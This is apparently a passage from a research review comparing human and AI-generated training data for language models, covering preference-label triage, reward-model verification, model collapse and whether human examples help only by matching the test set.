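Most of the benefit from the generated pairs came from the first few hundred dollars' worth, and adding more did little or even harmed the model. One model's answers beat the reference answers 87.6% of the time at its best, but only 79.4% of the time when the budget rose to $1,000. All the pairs came from one small generator, so later ones may have added little that was new. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) reports many near-duplicates in generated data, even for a task as simple as judging sentiment.

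On helpfulness, human pairs beat the best generated set for two of the three models, but this took a much larger budget of $13,000 for 10,000 pairs. On summaries, human pairs did not match the best generated set for any model.

Banerjee and colleagues also split $13,000 between human and generated data, and the mixtures almost always did worse than the better source alone. For Llama 3.1 8B on summaries, the win rate was 52% to 56% with mixed data, 59% with human data and 72% with generated data. These results are compatible with Ashok and May's because every mixture contained at least 9,500 human pairs, so the experiment did not test whether a few hundred human pairs would improve a large generated set. It also did not use a frontier model as the generator. Banerjee and colleagues leave both questions to future work.

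### Choosing which preferences people label

That experiment mixed human and generated pairs without regard to which pairs most needed human judgement. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a model label every pair, then sent people the ones it had probably mislabelled. This is a form of triage, but a reward model, which learns from preference pairs to score each answer, identifies the likely errors.

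1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The reward model scores both answers in each pair. The pairs are then ranked by how far the answer GPT-4o chose outscores the one it rejected.
3. A large positive gap means that the label fits the patterns in the rest of the data and is probably right. A small or negative gap means that the pair is hard or the label is probably wrong.
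4. The program reverses the labels with the most negative gaps, and people label the pairs just above them.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the most trustworthy AI labels, and the process repeats.

The researchers used two datasets, HH-RLHF (conversations) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts), and took the human labels from those datasets. On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs helped only slightly.

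Choosing the right pairs barely improved accuracy without two other steps: repeating each human label several times in the training data and removing doubtful AI labels. In a test on HH-RLHF, accuracy after five rounds was 75.7% with no human labels, 75.8% with human labels but without those two steps, and 87.7% with the full method. Without the two steps, the wrong AI labels outweighed the human corrections.

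Models trained on the resulting labels also did slightly better than models trained on human labels for every pair. On HH-RLHF, an AI judge preferred their answers to those of the model they all started from 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for all-human labels and 49.2% for AI labels alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that their filtering removed noise from the human labels.

The second opinion can come from a stronger AI judge instead of a person. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) send only the doubtful cases to such a judge, because it handles unfamiliar inputs better but costs too much to run on everything.

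### Human verification in Skywork-Reward-V2

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied human checking to a much larger collection of 40 million public preference pairs, which they used to train reward models. Over 99% of the pairs included text written by models.

People took part only in the first stage, which covered about a million pairs over eight rounds. In each round, annotators labelled some pairs following a detailed protocol. They could consult search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final judgement themselves. AI judges labelled many more pairs, and each prompt included similar pairs that people had already labelled. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones. Where the model was wrong or had low confidence, the system retrieved up to eight similar pairs for the next round. The human labels served mainly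 to guide the AI judges and to reveal the reward model's weaknesses.

The second stage ran without people. A pair could keep its existing label if the reward model agreed with it. Otherwise, AI judges decided. The researchers also trained a separate reward model only on human-verified pairs and used it as another filter. About 26 million pairs remained. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 out of 100 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large.

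Liu and colleagues compared several versions of the first round to see what humans contributed. Filtering new pairs with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering them with human annotators raised it by 2.3 points. In a separate comparison, the same annotators worked with different amounts of help.

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
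|---|---|---|
| No new pairs (the starting model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written criteria for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also the full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The annotators labelled a different set of pairs under each condition, and those sets could differ by up to 0.6 points before any checking. This difference may explain the gain from unaided people as well as the gain from AI judges. Most of the benefit appeared when people had guidance and could look things up. The study did not test people with search engines alone, so some of that benefit may have come from the AI assistants.

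These comparisons cover only the first of the eight rounds, because repeating the whole process would have taken too long. The AI judges are also dated, and Liu and colleagues could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models of the time at scale. They leave open whether such models could do the work without people.

### When selection improves generated data

Both projects rely on selection to keep bad labels out of training. Without it, a model trained on another model's output can end up worse than the model that produced the data, a problem known as model collapse. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good the selection has to be. Their theorem covers a simple case with two possible labels and unlimited generated examples. A verifier, which can be a person, a program or a model, decides which examples to keep. Training succeeds if

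On average, checking keeps more right examples than wrong ones when (share of examples that are right) × (chance of keeping a right one) > (share that are wrong) × (chance of keeping a wrong one).

In other words, right examples must outnumber wrong ones after selection.

Suppose 70% of 1,000 generated labels are wrong, and the verifier keeps 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It keeps 270 right labels and 210 wrong ones, so training succeeds even though nearly half the labels it keeps are wrong. If 80% of the labels were wrong, the same verifier would keep 180 right and 240 wrong, and the model would learn the opposite of the truth. With no verifier, training fails once more than half the labels are wrong.

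The switch from success to failure is sharp only with unlimited data, and in practice it is more gradual. Feng and colleagues trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues (numbers that summarise how a matrix transforms space) and used its answers to train new models. Even with 10 million unchecked answers, a new model did worse than the first. When a program kept only answers within 1% of the true values, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model still beat the first when the verifier let through roughly half of the wrong answers.

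Selecting news summaries was harder because there was no exact answer to check against. Llama 2 wrote the summaries, and the researchers tested both Llama 2 and Llama 3 as verifiers. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but training on its selections worked about as well as training on a random selection. Training on Llama 2's own selections worked better. A stronger model is not always a better verifier, so before relying on a verifier, a project should measure how often it keeps correct examples and how often it keeps incorrect ones.

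Repeated training also passes on the verifier's biases. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) proves, for a simple statistical model, that early gains do not last unless the verifier is unbiased. After many rounds, the model converges on the verifier's knowledge. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges but not where it ends up. The early gains can still be large. In one experiment, an image generator that started with 500 handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds of filtered retraining, until its images looked about as good as those from a generator trained on the full dataset.

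### Extra information or a match with the test set

In Ashok and May's main experiments, the test questions came from the same datasets as the human training examples. The 125 human examples may have supplied something that GPT-3.5's examples lacked, or they may only have shown the model how the people who made that dataset phrase their answers and decide borderline cases.

Ashok and May tested this by training on some fact-verification datasets and testing on another. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

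| Trained on | Tested on | All human | 75% generated | All generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER and SciFact | WANLI | 70.0 | 64.8 | 64.4 |
| WANLI and SciFact | FEVER | 83.0 | 78.9 | 76.0 |
| FEVER and WANLI | SciFact | 71.8 | 66.4 | 64.4 |

Human data was still six to seven points better, so its advantage does not come only from matching one dataset. But performance declined steadily as human examples were replaced, and replacing the last quarter of them lowered it by at most three points. The last few human examples therefore seem to be unusually valuable only when they come from the same dataset as the test.

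The question-answering results suggest that answer length is one reason. GPT-3.5 wrote longer answers than people did, and a model that learns to do the same loses points for answers that are right but too long. On QAConv, going from 90% to 100% generated data cut the share of answers that exactly matched the reference from 29.0% to 23.5%. The share that contained the reference answer fell much less, from 36.0% to 34.3%. Length does not explain everything, because on ROPES the share containing the reference answer fell from 71.5% to 63.9%.

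People also tended to write questions whose answers were near the start of the passage, while GPT-3.5's questions drew on more of the text. A model that learns this human pattern would score better on a test written by similar people, but might do worse for users who ask about the rest of a document.

The preference studies are evidence against the idea that human data helps only by matching the test. Banerjee and colleagues took their helpfulness test from HH-RLHF, yet models trained on human pairs from that dataset did worse than models trained on human pairs from HelpSteer3, whose annotators had followed explicit guidelines. Training on a third human source, which inferred preferences from votes on Reddit comments, left every model worse than before training. How people produced the labels mattered more than whether the data resembled the test. However, an AI judge scored these models,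 and its scores may differ from people's.

The gains in Skywork-Reward-V2 are also hard to explain by a match in style between its training data and the benchmarks, since the benchmarks came from other research groups and several include problems with checkable answers. But its annotators could look up facts and have code run, so the extra information may have come as much from those tools as from the annotators.

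Feng and colleagues' most striking result fits both explanations. They selected the generated summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Training on the top 12.5% produced a better model than training on the full set of human summaries. But the final test also counted words shared with human summaries, so the training data was selected for the same quality that the test measured.

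Matching a dataset's conventions can be useful in itself. A company that wants short answers, or has its own rule for when a source supports a claim, needs a model that follows those conventions, and 125 examples may be a cheap way to teach them. To find out whether the examples taught anything more, the company could have a different group of people write a second test and measure how much of the gain remains on it.
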